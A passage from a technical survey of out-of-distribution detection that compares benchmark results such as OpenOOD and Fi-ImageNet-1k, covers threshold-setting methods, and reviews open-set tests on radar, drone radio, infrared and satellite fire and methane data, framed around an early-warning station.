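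Other explanations concern what real models learn. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to sensitivity to low-level statistics, such as those of neighboring pixels, which can outweigh a picture's content. Ren and colleagues (2019) responded by separating the likelihood of the foreground from that of the background, and Van Amersfoort and colleagues described the results as promising on selected datasets. Zhang and colleagues, as described earlier, instead blame errors in the estimated density. These explanations are compatible, and none alone accounts for every case. A station that used likelihood as an alarm would therefore have to test it on many kinds of unfamiliar input before trusting it.

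### Vision-language and diffusion models

A vision-language model takes its classes from a list of names, so engineers can add names for possible unfamiliar objects. Suppose a picture gets a logit of 28 for "missile" and 27 for "satellite". With only these two names, the model gives "missile" a probability of 73 percent. If engineers add "moon" and it gets a logit of 31, "missile" falls to 5 percent and "moon" gets 94 percent. The added names act like outliers supplied in words. Engineers can add many of them with little effort, but an input whose cause resembles none of the listed names still gets one of them. The method also requires a model trained on many examples of the relevant sensor data paired with text.

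Diffusion models are generative models that learn to remove noise from data in many small steps. To flag unfamiliar inputs with one, engineers add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. A model trained only on familiar data tends to restore unfamiliar inputs less accurately. Adding a little noise tests fine detail, while adding a lot tests overall structure.

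Jaziri and colleagues keep the measurements from different noise levels as a list instead of combining them into one score, which they note can show that an input is unfamiliar but not in what way. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, existing scores separated most unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. With a diffusion model trained on pictures of butterflies, a measure of structural similarity was good at detecting flipped pictures and pictures with a black patch, while a measure of perceptual similarity responded more to pictures from other collections. Their method matched or exceeded leading detectors and could also sort unfamiliar inputs by type.

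At a warning station, the kind of unfamiliarity could matter as much as the flag itself. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which known classes look different, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes, typically because new classes appear. A missile recorded by an aging receiver would be covariate shift, and the staff should keep the label "missile". The moon would be semantic shift, and they should discard that label. A diffusion model might help tell the two apart, but someone would first have to learn how each kind of shift appears in the model's measurements.

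### Setting a threshold without examples of the unknown

Engineers who have no unfamiliar examples can set the threshold from familiar ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual procedure for nearest-neighbor distances. Engineers choose an acceptable share of false flags, α, sort the scores of n familiar inputs from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position n · (1 − α). With 10,000 familiar tracks and an α of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the 9,990th score, and ten tracks lie above it. A station with 1,000 familiar tracks a day would then get about one false flag a day.

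The tracks used to set the threshold should not come from the training data. A network fits its training tracks unusually well, so their scores are too low and the threshold would produce more false flags than planned. The estimate is also imprecise because it relies on few extreme cases. If ten of 10,000 tracks exceed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Engineers have to repeat the calculation if the distribution of familiar tracks changes, for example because the receiver ages or satellites become more common.

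This procedure controls how often the system flags familiar inputs but doesn't measure how many unfamiliar ones it misses. DeVries and Taylor found that small changes in the threshold can greatly affect a detector's quality. They therefore let familiar inputs that the network misclassified stand in for unfamiliar ones, and choose the threshold that best separates these errors from correct answers. The stand-ins take no extra work to collect, but they are by definition inputs the network found difficult. Silent misclassification involves inputs the network finds easy, so a threshold chosen this way may work well on confusing tracks but miss a confident error.

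Engineers can also create unfamiliar inputs by leaving some known data out of training. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* describes such a test for feature collapse, in which engineers hold back data with a chosen feature, retrain the model on the rest, and examine how it represents the data they held back. The same approach works for thresholds. The toy detector's engineers could remove every satellite from the training data, retrain, and count how many satellites the new detector flags. Repeating this with meteors and aircraft would show how much the result varies between kinds of object. If the detector flags 90 percent of the satellites but only 30 percent of the aircraft, no single figure describes its performance on unknown objects, and engineers can't tell which result the next unknown object will resemble.

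## What benchmark comparisons of these methods show

Holding back the satellites or the aircraft tests one detector on one kind of unfamiliar object. To compare many methods, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test data and scoring rules. In a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, one dataset counts as familiar and several others as unfamiliar. Researchers train a classifier on the familiar dataset, give it new images from all the datasets, use each method to compute an OOD score for each image, and rank the methods by AUROC and FPR95.

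### How OpenOOD works

Several recent comparisons follow the rules of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and software package. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Jingyang Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to large collections of photographs and tested about 40 methods. The benchmark's four standard tests each use a different familiar dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

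In the CIFAR-10 test, a network learns from 50,000 photographs, with another 1,000 for tuning and 9,000 for the final test. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes because they overlap with the familiar classes.

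Some methods need unfamiliar examples for training or tuning. OpenOOD supplies these in a separate set that shares no categories with the unfamiliar images in the final test. In the first version of the benchmark, some categories used as training outliers also appeared in the test, so a method could learn to recognize those "unknown" categories directly, which is ordinary classification.

ImageNet has 1,000 familiar classes, which makes it hard to say which other objects count as similar, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors handled them. They labeled the two hardest, SSB-hard and NINCO, as near-OOD and the three easiest as far-OOD. Scores on near-OOD images in the ImageNet test are lower partly because of this grouping, so they aren't independent evidence that visual similarity causes the difficulty.

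OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred pictures, drawings and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes and counts them as familiar. A detector has to accept a blurred picture of a dog and still reject a picture of an unknown animal. Every method tested performed considerably worse on this version than on the standard one. The same difficulty would arise at a radar station with an aging receiver, where a detector might flag ordinary satellites because their recorded echoes had changed.

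FPR95 has two meanings in published comparisons. As defined earlier, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. In the ten-track example with the meteor trail at 0.08, the first definition gives 20 percent. The second gives 60 percent, because a threshold low enough to flag the scientific rocket at 0.03 also flags three of the five familiar tracks. AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as the positives.

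### Scores on near and far images

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares twelve methods on OpenOOD's ImageNet test. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for six of them, averaged over the datasets in each group. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Method | What the score uses | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
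|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | largest class probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| GEN | spread of the top class probabilities | 76.9 | 89.8 | 76.3 | 91.3 |
| ASH | energy after pruning and rescaling features | 78.2 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| AdaSCALE | energy after rescaling features for each image | 84.4 | 97.3 | 74.0 | 88.1 |
| RMDS++ | Mahalanobis distance on normalized features, relative to all training data | 77.6 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 92.8 |
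| Vendi Novelty Score | how much an image adds to the diversity of each class | 79.1 | 96.1 | 79.6 | 92.7 |

On ResNet-50, the best method in the table improves on softmax confidence by 12 points for far-OOD images and by 8 points for near-OOD ones. That is real progress since 2016, but with an AUROC of 84.4 percent, the detector still ranks about one in six pairs of near-OOD and familiar images in the wrong order. The Vendi Novelty Score is near the top of all four columns but leads none. The comparison is not fully independent because Pasarkar and Dieng invented the score, though they do report where other methods beat it.

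Training with outliers can also help. In OpenOOD's results for CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for ordinary softmax confidence. The far-OOD gain was smaller, from 77.8 to 81.4 percent. This difference may be partly because the training outliers and one of the two near-OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet, both came from ImageNet. On the 200-class ImageNet test, outlier exposure raised AUROC by 1.5 points on near-OOD images but lowered it by 1.1 points on far-OOD ones.

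Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that ordinary outlier exposure goes too far when it teaches a network to spread its probability evenly across the known classes. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than a cat. Their version keeps some of that resemblance in the training target. They report that it lowers the FPR95 of outlier exposure by 0.6 to 2.4 percent on near-OOD images and 2.1 to 9.1 percent on far-OOD images, depending on the familiar dataset.

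### What an FPR95 of 64 percent means

One of the hardest recent tests takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images. An earlier project had relabeled all 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to these. Two trained annotators examined each image, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish originally labeled an electric ray.

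Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detection scores on each of eight classifiers. The best result was an FPR95 of 64.4 percent, for a variant of the Mahalanobis score on DINOv3, a very large pretrained network. At that rate, the detector would miss about 64 of every 100 unfamiliar images while mistakenly flagging 5 of every 100 familiar ones. With ResNet-50, the best score missed 80 of 100 unfamiliar images. No combination of model and detector in the study, including those based on vision-language models, had an FPR95 below 51 percent.

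These images are unusually difficult because human checkers had already accepted them as members of the wrong class, so the 64 percent is not a general rate for unknown objects. With EVA-02, one of the stronger classifiers, the FPR95 was 3.8 times as high on this collection as on NINCO, although the familiar classes were the same.

### No method wins throughout

In the OpenOOD results, nearest-neighbor distance had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, 90.6 percent, among the scores that need no special training. On ImageNet it reached 71.1 percent, below the 76.0 percent of plain softmax confidence. ASH had the highest AUROC in that group on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it reached 75.3 percent, below softmax confidence at 88.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller network for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, so these reversals may come from the network as well as the data.

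The table above uses the same familiar and unfamiliar images in every row, so it isolates the effect of the network. On far-OOD images, ASH falls from 95.7 percent with ResNet-50 to 51.6 percent with ViT-B/16, barely better than chance. AdaSCALE falls from first place to fourth, and RMDS++ rises from fourth to first. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest that methods that rescale features assume familiar images activate a network more strongly on average than unfamiliar ones, and that this may not be true of transformers.

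In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied more factors at once. They trained a convolutional network and adapted a pretrained vision transformer on four small image collections, used three training methods, and compared 22 scores. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by distances measured with CLIP, a vision-language model. Because small differences in rank can arise by chance, they looked for groups of scores that were statistically tied for first place.

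With the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were usually in the leading group for near images. Scores based on where an input's features lie relative to class averages and decision boundaries became more competitive on more distant images. With the transformer, no family of scores dominated on near images, and scores that measure the error in reconstructing features from a compressed version did well on middle and far ones. The leading group also depended on the training method. When the network was trained with an option to partly abstain from answering, the Mahalanobis distance joined that group on some far images.

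Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define "near" and "far" relative to the training data. Images of house numbers count as "middle" for networks trained on CIFAR but as "far" for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. They compare unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the classifier labeled correctly, and they rank scores mainly by two measures other than AUROC. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with the table above. When they used FPR95 instead, the score that originally ranked first was still in the leading group in 83 percent of 48 comparisons.

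In a paper at the computer-vision conference WACV 2026, Krumpl and colleagues varied only how networks were trained. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, the study compared 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 design, trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detection scores and eight unfamiliar datasets. No score was best for every network. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy from networks trained to resist manipulated images to those trained by the original recipe. It then fell slightly for networks that gained further accuracy through strong regularization, such as training on blends of two images.

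In a similar case from OpenOOD, adding blended images to the training of a 200-class ImageNet network raised its accuracy from 86.4 to 87.3 percent. Near-OOD AUROC rose by 0.8 points for softmax confidence but fell by 3 points for ASH. Retraining a classifier to make it more accurate may therefore weaken the detector meant to catch its errors, and an accuracy test would not reveal this.

A method's best settings may not carry over from one dataset to another. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) combined scores from several layers of seven kinds of pretrained network. The best combinations were similar for a given familiar dataset but differed greatly between datasets.

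Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a new network. They measured how tightly the network's features cluster by class on its training data, which requires no unfamiliar images, and used this to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best available score was 55 to 80 percent smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. In these tests, the predictor had learned from one convolutional design and was choosing for another. But an engineer would still have to pick the right score from the shortlist, and for 47 ImageNet models a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

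### Contaminated test sets

A benchmark gives misleading results if some of its "unfamiliar" images contain familiar objects. If 10 of 100 images labeled unfamiliar actually show a known class, a perfect detector would accept nearly all ten as familiar, and its FPR95 would be close to 10 percent instead of zero. The makers of NINCO inspected samples from the older ImageNet test sets and, according to Rozumnyi and colleagues, found familiar objects in each sample.

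Image processing can instead inflate scores. OpenOOD excludes resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, because the resizing left obvious artifacts. A detector can score well on these images by responding to the artifacts rather than to the new content. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier still test on a resized version of LSUN, apparently the one OpenOOD excludes.

Benchmark designers have responded by removing overlapping images, as in OpenOOD, or by checking every image by hand, as in NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues object that these sets still include pictures from outside ImageNet, and that a detector might respond to differences in how the pictures were collected. Their own unfamiliar images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, which avoids this problem.

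Their result also shows that some of the supposedly familiar test images are in fact unfamiliar. The 655 images make up 1.3 percent of the ImageNet validation set, most of which OpenOOD uses as familiar test data. OpenOOD therefore counts it as an error when a detector correctly flags the Denison barb. The 95 percent threshold allows a detector to flag only 5 percent of the supposedly familiar images, and these errors could use up about a quarter of that allowance. The threshold would then be slightly too lenient, and more unfamiliar images would pass. This affects all methods, though not necessarily equally, and the effect is too small to explain why most unfamiliar images get through in the hardest tests.

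### Tuning on the outliers later tested

Many scores have adjustable settings, such as ODIN's temperature. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, for using images from the test collections to choose these settings. Users of a real detector cannot tune it this way because they don't have examples of the next unfamiliar object. Reported performance may therefore be too high.

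Under OpenOOD's stricter rules, both methods did worse than the baseline they were designed to beat. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, AUROC was 82.9 percent for ODIN and 84.2 percent for the Mahalanobis score, against 88.0 percent for softmax confidence. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only 55.4 percent. The tuning rule may not be the only cause, since Zhang and colleagues also used different networks and test images. Later work on RMDS++ suggests that the original Mahalanobis score performed poorly because features varied greatly in length, which normalization corrects.

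OpenOOD addresses the criticism by tuning on categories that do not appear in the test. For CIFAR, however, the tuning images come from 20 held-out categories of Tiny ImageNet, and the near-OOD test includes other categories from the same dataset. Pasarkar and Dieng instead tuned on images of random noise, which reveal nothing about the test images, though they acknowledge that noise may not represent what a detector meets in use. Engineers can thus keep information about the test out of a detector's settings, but they cannot ensure that those settings suit kinds of input they have never seen.

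### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that better test images and fairer tuning would not help if a classifier's scores measure its uncertainty among the known classes or distance in its features instead of unfamiliarity. An unfamiliar input can be classified with confidence and have features close to those of familiar inputs.

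In one demonstration, researchers trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for cats and dogs overlapped. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7 percent for detecting the dogs. The opposite error, treating a familiar input as unfamiliar, occurs with photographs that contain several ImageNet objects, because the network is uncertain which object to name. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60 percent.

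A detector may be unable to pick out useful features even when the network has learned them. Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to find which features mattered most, and detection with the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. But with one vision transformer, the features chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on two others. Engineers can't tell which features to keep unless they know in advance where the unfamiliar inputs will come from.

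Adding an extra class for unknown objects has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Estimating the density of familiar data does not avoid the objection. In another of their examples, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve centered on 2. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 86 percent. A badly wrong model that centers the familiar data on a very large negative number flags the highest values and has an AUROC of 92 percent. The wrong model does better because the unfamiliar values mostly lie above 0. If they had been centered on −2, it would have done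 much worse than chance. A more accurate model of familiar data is therefore not always better at detecting a particular kind of unfamiliar input.

A score can still be useful if it doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly. An AUROC of 97 percent on far-OOD images shows that such a score works quite well for those images and that network. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes give reasonable results, and they recommend extensive pretraining over many classes as a useful step. But they object that success on one set of images doesn't assure success on the next. The methods' rankings change between networks and datasets, which supports this objection.

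The evidence on outlier exposure is mixed. Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on familiar classes in altered pictures by more than 10 percent. In OpenOOD, it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only about 0.4 points for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A station might accept outlier exposure if its sensor were very stable, but not if receiver aging regularly changed the echoes of known objects.

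Li and colleagues are probably right that no classifier can reliably reveal a difference it never learned to represent. But their experiments also depend on which datasets were chosen, so they don't establish how often this failure will occur.

### Unknowns that somebody chose

For every benchmark, people have to know what the unfamiliar images show to confirm that none belongs to a familiar class. In the CIFAR-10 test, the images unfamiliar to the network are digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and the objects in two other labeled collections, all of which researchers can identify. A high score therefore measures performance on kinds of unfamiliar input that researchers anticipated.

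The images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found come closest to an exception. Nobody put them into ImageNet as a test of unknown objects, and they went unrecognized for years. But the annotators still had to identify each object before including it, and they excluded 980 of the 2,597 candidates because they could not settle on a label, sometimes because the picture was too damaged. Some of the excluded images may have shown the kind of object that a detector's users would find hardest to explain.

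Averaging results across test datasets makes those datasets look more representative of unfamiliar inputs than they are. With ResNet-50, the Vendi Novelty Score had an AUROC of 98.4 percent on pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist and 73.8 percent on SSB-hard. The average gives each dataset equal weight, although nothing indicates how likely the next unfamiliar input is to resemble either one. Suppose a detector lets through 10 percent of the inputs from each of nine datasets and all of those from a tenth. Its average miss rate is 19 percent, but it would miss every input like those in the tenth dataset.

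Testing on more datasets covers more of the kinds of unfamiliar input that researchers anticipate, and often exposes failures that an earlier test missed. It also gives researchers more datasets to design for. They tend to publish methods that do well on the standard datasets, so repeated use of the same few may gradually favor methods suited to those datasets, even if nobody tunes on the test images.

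A benchmark based on the Air Force's 1957 specification would have included meteors and atmospheric phenomena but not the moon. Engineers could have checked every echo, kept the tuning data separate and reported an excellent AUROC without learning how the detector would respond to echoes from the moon.

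## Tests on radar, infrared and other sensor data

The benchmark comparisons above used photographs, but warning sensors record echoes, heat and radio signals, often with low resolution and much noise. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, argue that results on photographs may not carry over to radar images because radar images usually have lower resolution, different targets scatter microwaves in similar ways, and overlapping echoes produce a grainy pattern called speckle. These properties could make an unfamiliar object look more like a familiar one. But unfamiliar objects might be easier to detect with a sensor that always records the same kind of scene, because familiar inputs would vary less.

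### Radar images of ten vehicles

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) makes an image of the ground by combining echoes that a moving radar collects along its path. A widely used test collection, MSTAR, contains SAR images of ten vehicles, mostly military, seen from every side. When all ten are in the training data, some common networks reach 99 percent accuracy, according to *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024).

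Lee and Kim trained a small convolutional network on some of the vehicles and withheld the others. They then computed each test image's Mahalanobis distance to each known class. Each class's threshold was the largest distance from that class to any of its training images, and they counted a test image as unknown if it was beyond every threshold. The table shows results for five choices of withheld vehicles, with a quarter of the training images.

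| Withheld vehicles | Accuracy on known vehicles | Withheld vehicles rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 85.3% | 79.6% | 91.0% |
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 85.9% | 8.9% | 44.9% |
| BMP2, BTR70, D7, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 90.0% | 39.7% | 71.6% |
| 2S1, BMP2, BTR70 | 100% | 1.3% | 46.3% |
| all except 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2 | 99.0% | 21.6% | 91.8% |

The first two rows use the same ten vehicles, with the known and withheld groups swapped. Accuracy on known vehicles hardly changed, but the share of withheld vehicles rejected fell from 79.6 to 8.9 percent. With only the first split tested, the detector would have looked fairly good. In the second row, the AUROC is below 50 percent, so the withheld vehicles tended to score as more familiar than the known ones. The known group in that row included a bulldozer, a truck and two tanks. The network may have told these apart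 without learning the details that distinguish lighter armored vehicles. That would be feature collapse, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

In the last row, the detector rejected only 21.6 percent of the withheld vehicles because the thresholds were too loose, even though its AUROC was slightly higher than in the first row. Lee and Kim found the same effect when they varied the amount of training data for the first split. With all the training images, the AUROC was 92.9 percent but the detector rejected only 8.7 percent of the withheld vehicles. With a tenth of the images, it rejected all of them, but accuracy on the known vehicles fell to 1.9 percent.

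The rule for setting the threshold probably explains much of this. The largest of several hundred distances tends to exceed the largest of a few dozen, so adding training images tends to raise the threshold. With very few images, the network and the class statistics may fit the training data so closely that new images of the same vehicles fall outside the threshold.

A high rejection rate can also be misleading by itself. OpenMax adds a probability for "unknown" based on distances from class averages. In the second split, it rejected 84.6 percent of withheld vehicles, but its accuracy on known vehicles was only 21.1 percent because it rejected most of those too.

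Lee and Kim's own method compares images in pairs and uses the differences between their features, which removes some of the background clutter the images share. Combined with the Mahalanobis distance, the method raised the rejection rate for withheld vehicles in the second split from 8.9 to 35.3 percent, but still missed nearly two thirds of them.

### The three-standard-deviation rule

A threshold based on the average distance is less sensitive to a single extreme image. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, use such a rule to recognize drones by their radio signals. For each known type, they set

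threshold = μ + 3σ

where μ is the mean Mahalanobis distance within the class and σ is the standard deviation of those distances. They then reject a signal if its distance to the nearest class exceeds that class's threshold.

Suppose recordings of one drone have a mean distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is 3.5. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the rule wrongly rejects about 0.13 percent of this drone's recordings, or one in 740. Liu and colleagues say 99.7 percent fall within three standard deviations, but that figure also excludes unusually small distances, which this rule accepts.

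Distances can't be negative, so a normal distribution is at best an approximation. It works well enough if the features are normally distributed. The calculated false rejection rate is then 0.9 percent with one feature and 0.3 percent with ten, and it approaches 0.13 percent as the number of features grows.

The approximation can fail badly if a class has more than one form. In the data used by Liu and colleagues, one type of drone produced different signals when hovering, recording and navigating. Suppose 90 percent of a drone's recordings come from hovering, with distances averaging 2, and 10 percent from navigating, with distances averaging 6. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. For the combined recordings,

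μ = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4

σ = √(0.5² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4²) = 1.3

and the threshold is 6.3. The rule now rejects 27 percent of the navigating recordings, or 2.7 percent of the total, which is about 20 times the expected rate. It also accepts an unfamiliar drone at a distance of 4, although that is four standard deviations from the average of either group and almost no recording of the known drone lies there.

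Without assumptions about the distribution's shape, the rule guarantees only that at most 10 percent of the distances used to compute it are above the threshold. The percentile threshold described earlier doesn't depend on the shape and would control false rejections, but it would not help with the unfamiliar drone at a distance of 4 in the example. Engineers would need to model the two groups separately.

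Liu and colleagues tested the rule on recordings of 24 drone types, 18 known and six withheld. They chart the true and assigned classes, and describe the withheld drones as successfully rejected.

### Drone radio signals and aircraft echoes

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, report one of the best results on measured sensor data. They used radio recordings of 24 drones and flight controllers, plus a class for background signals. They trained a network on 20 of the 25 classes. It was 95.1 percent accurate on those and rejected 96.1 percent of signals from the other five. To prepare it for unknown drones, they generated artificial signals, kept the ones it misclassified, and retrained its last layer with these as an extra class.

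The rejection rate depended heavily on cleaning the recordings first. Without cleaning, it fell to 65.0 percent, while accuracy on known classes was almost the same, at 94.6 percent. Cleaning includes discarding stretches where the signal is below a noise threshold, so some of the uncleaned recordings of missed drones may have contained little except background, which was one of the known classes. Gao and colleagues also used only recordings made indoors or at short distances outdoors, because some of the more distant signals were too weak to train on. A warning sensor would have to handle such weak signals.

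High-resolution range profiles are closer than SAR images to what a radar could record of a fast-moving object, because a radar can collect them much faster. Each profile lists echo strengths at successive distances along the radar's line of sight. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, simulated profiles of 12 aircraft as recorded by a radar that an opponent was jamming. With nine aircraft known and three withheld, their network had 96.3 percent accuracy on the known aircraft and an AUROC of 90.5 percent.

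At the threshold Zhao and colleagues chose, the system accepted 99.75 percent of known aircraft. They don't report what share of the withheld profiles it rejected, but that share can be estimated to be at most about 91 percent from the AUROC of 90.5 percent, provided both figures use the same score. A detector that rejects a share r of the withheld profiles at that threshold rejects at least the same share at every stricter one, so its AUROC must be at least 0.9975 × r. The share could also be much lower, because an AUROC of 90.5 percent is compatible with catching almost none of the unknown aircraft at a threshold that accepts nearly every known one.

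Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) obtained much worse results in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*. A drone's spinning rotors change the frequency of its radar echo in a regular pattern called a micro-Doppler signature. The researchers simulated these signatures for five kinds of drone and a bird. They also added artificial training examples from two generators. One was given only the name of the drone, while the other had to match physical quantities such as blade length and rotor speed. The table shows how well each version worked as they withheld more drones.

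| Withheld drones | Known accuracy, ordinary generator | Known accuracy, physical generator | AUROC, ordinary generator | AUROC, physical generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| racing drone | 72.5% | 93.9% | 47.1% | 24.5% |
| racing drone, six-rotor drone | 75.1% | 93.0% | 63.0% | 48.9% |
| racing drone, six-rotor drone, fixed-wing drone | 91.8% | 97.3% | 30.1% | 56.4% |

The physical generator improved accuracy on known classes in every case, but detection of withheld drones was often at or below chance. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan emphasize that the features from the physical generator separated different unknown drones from one another much better. That could help staff sort drones that the detector has already flagged, but it wouldn't help the detector flag them. The AUROC figures also seem unstable. In another of their experiments with the same two drones withheld, the physical generator scored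 higher than the ordinary one, 55.7 to 45.5 percent.

Short-range radars that monitor people can also misclassify objects without warning. *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (2023) describes a system that labels human activity as normal or abnormal and gives one of these labels even to an unknown object. An energy score alone detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 90.7 percent, similar to the figure for simulated aircraft.

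### The same vehicles in visible light and infrared

Radar results are hard to compare with results on photographs because the objects, networks and numbers of classes all differ. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) made a better comparison in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* by testing the same method on visible and thermal infrared images of the same eight types of vehicle. They chose five types at random as known, withheld the other three, and repeated the test with different choices.

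Safaei and colleagues tested softmax confidence on visible and thermal images taken at one, two and three kilometers. With the distances combined, its AUROC was 94.7 percent on visible images and 92.0 percent on thermal ones. On thermal images, it fell from 94.3 percent at one kilometer to 86.1 percent at three. Distance seems to have mattered more than the type of camera, although the three-kilometer result had a standard deviation of about 7 points. The same method reached only 67.7 percent on CIFAR-10 photographs with six known and four withheld classes. Images from a military sensor are evidently not always harder than ordinary photographs, perhaps because a small set of vehicles varies less than everyday objects.

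Safaei and colleagues also measured how often the system correctly labeled a vehicle as one of the five known types or as "unknown". Softmax confidence scored 78.1 percent on the combined thermal images, and adding a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known vehicle raised this to 86.4 percent. These figures combine errors on known and withheld vehicles, so they don't give the rejection rate. The researchers cropped each vehicle out of its picture using position data supplied with the collection. An automatic system would first have to find the vehicle, and it might crop a hot rock or a patch of sunlight instead.

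### Fires and gas plumes seen from orbit

Finding a wildfire from space resembles finding a missile launch, since both require a sensor to pick out a small hot spot against a varied background. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned detector that the company OroraTech runs on its satellites. The detector uses a single band of mid-wave infrared light and is part of a system designed to send an alert within ten minutes of a satellite passing overhead. Many fires fill one pixel or less, and fires make up about one in 9,000 valid pixels in the test data.

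The best version had an F1 score of 0.744 for whole fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of fires that the detector finds and the share of its detections that are real fires. If both shares were equal, the detector would miss about a quarter of fires, and about a quarter of its alarms would be false. The score doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in routine operation, because all 839 scenes used for training and testing contain at least one confirmed fire. Most of the smaller tiles cut from these scenes contain no fire, but they may not represent the deserts, seas and cities that a satellite observes on other days.

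Sun glint, which is sunlight reflected toward the sensor, can look like heat from a fire. Rötzer and colleagues explain that older fire-detection systems first look for pixels hotter than their surroundings and then use hand-written rules to remove false alarms caused by glint and hot ground. Someone had to recognize each cause before writing a rule for it.

Detecting methane leaks presents a similar problem. Satellites and aircraft can detect methane because it absorbs certain wavelengths of reflected sunlight. In *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, Bue, Lee and colleagues (2025) list things that can be mistaken for a leak, including very bright surfaces, unusually hot spots, gas flares and faults in the sensor or data processing. They estimate that these false signals make up 1 to 5 percent of the pixels in a typical scene. Most of the false detections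 in their tests came from false signals with the size and shape of a real plume, which even experts can find hard to tell from the real thing.

### Checking a learned detection against physics

In *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reduced these errors by checking each learned detection against a physical model. Their system uses data from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station that measures 285 wavelengths of light. The system first calculates how strongly each pixel matches methane's absorption pattern. Five neural networks then search the resulting image for plume-like shapes. Finally, the system compares light from inside each candidate plume with light from similar ground outside it, and measures how well the difference fits methane's expected absorption.

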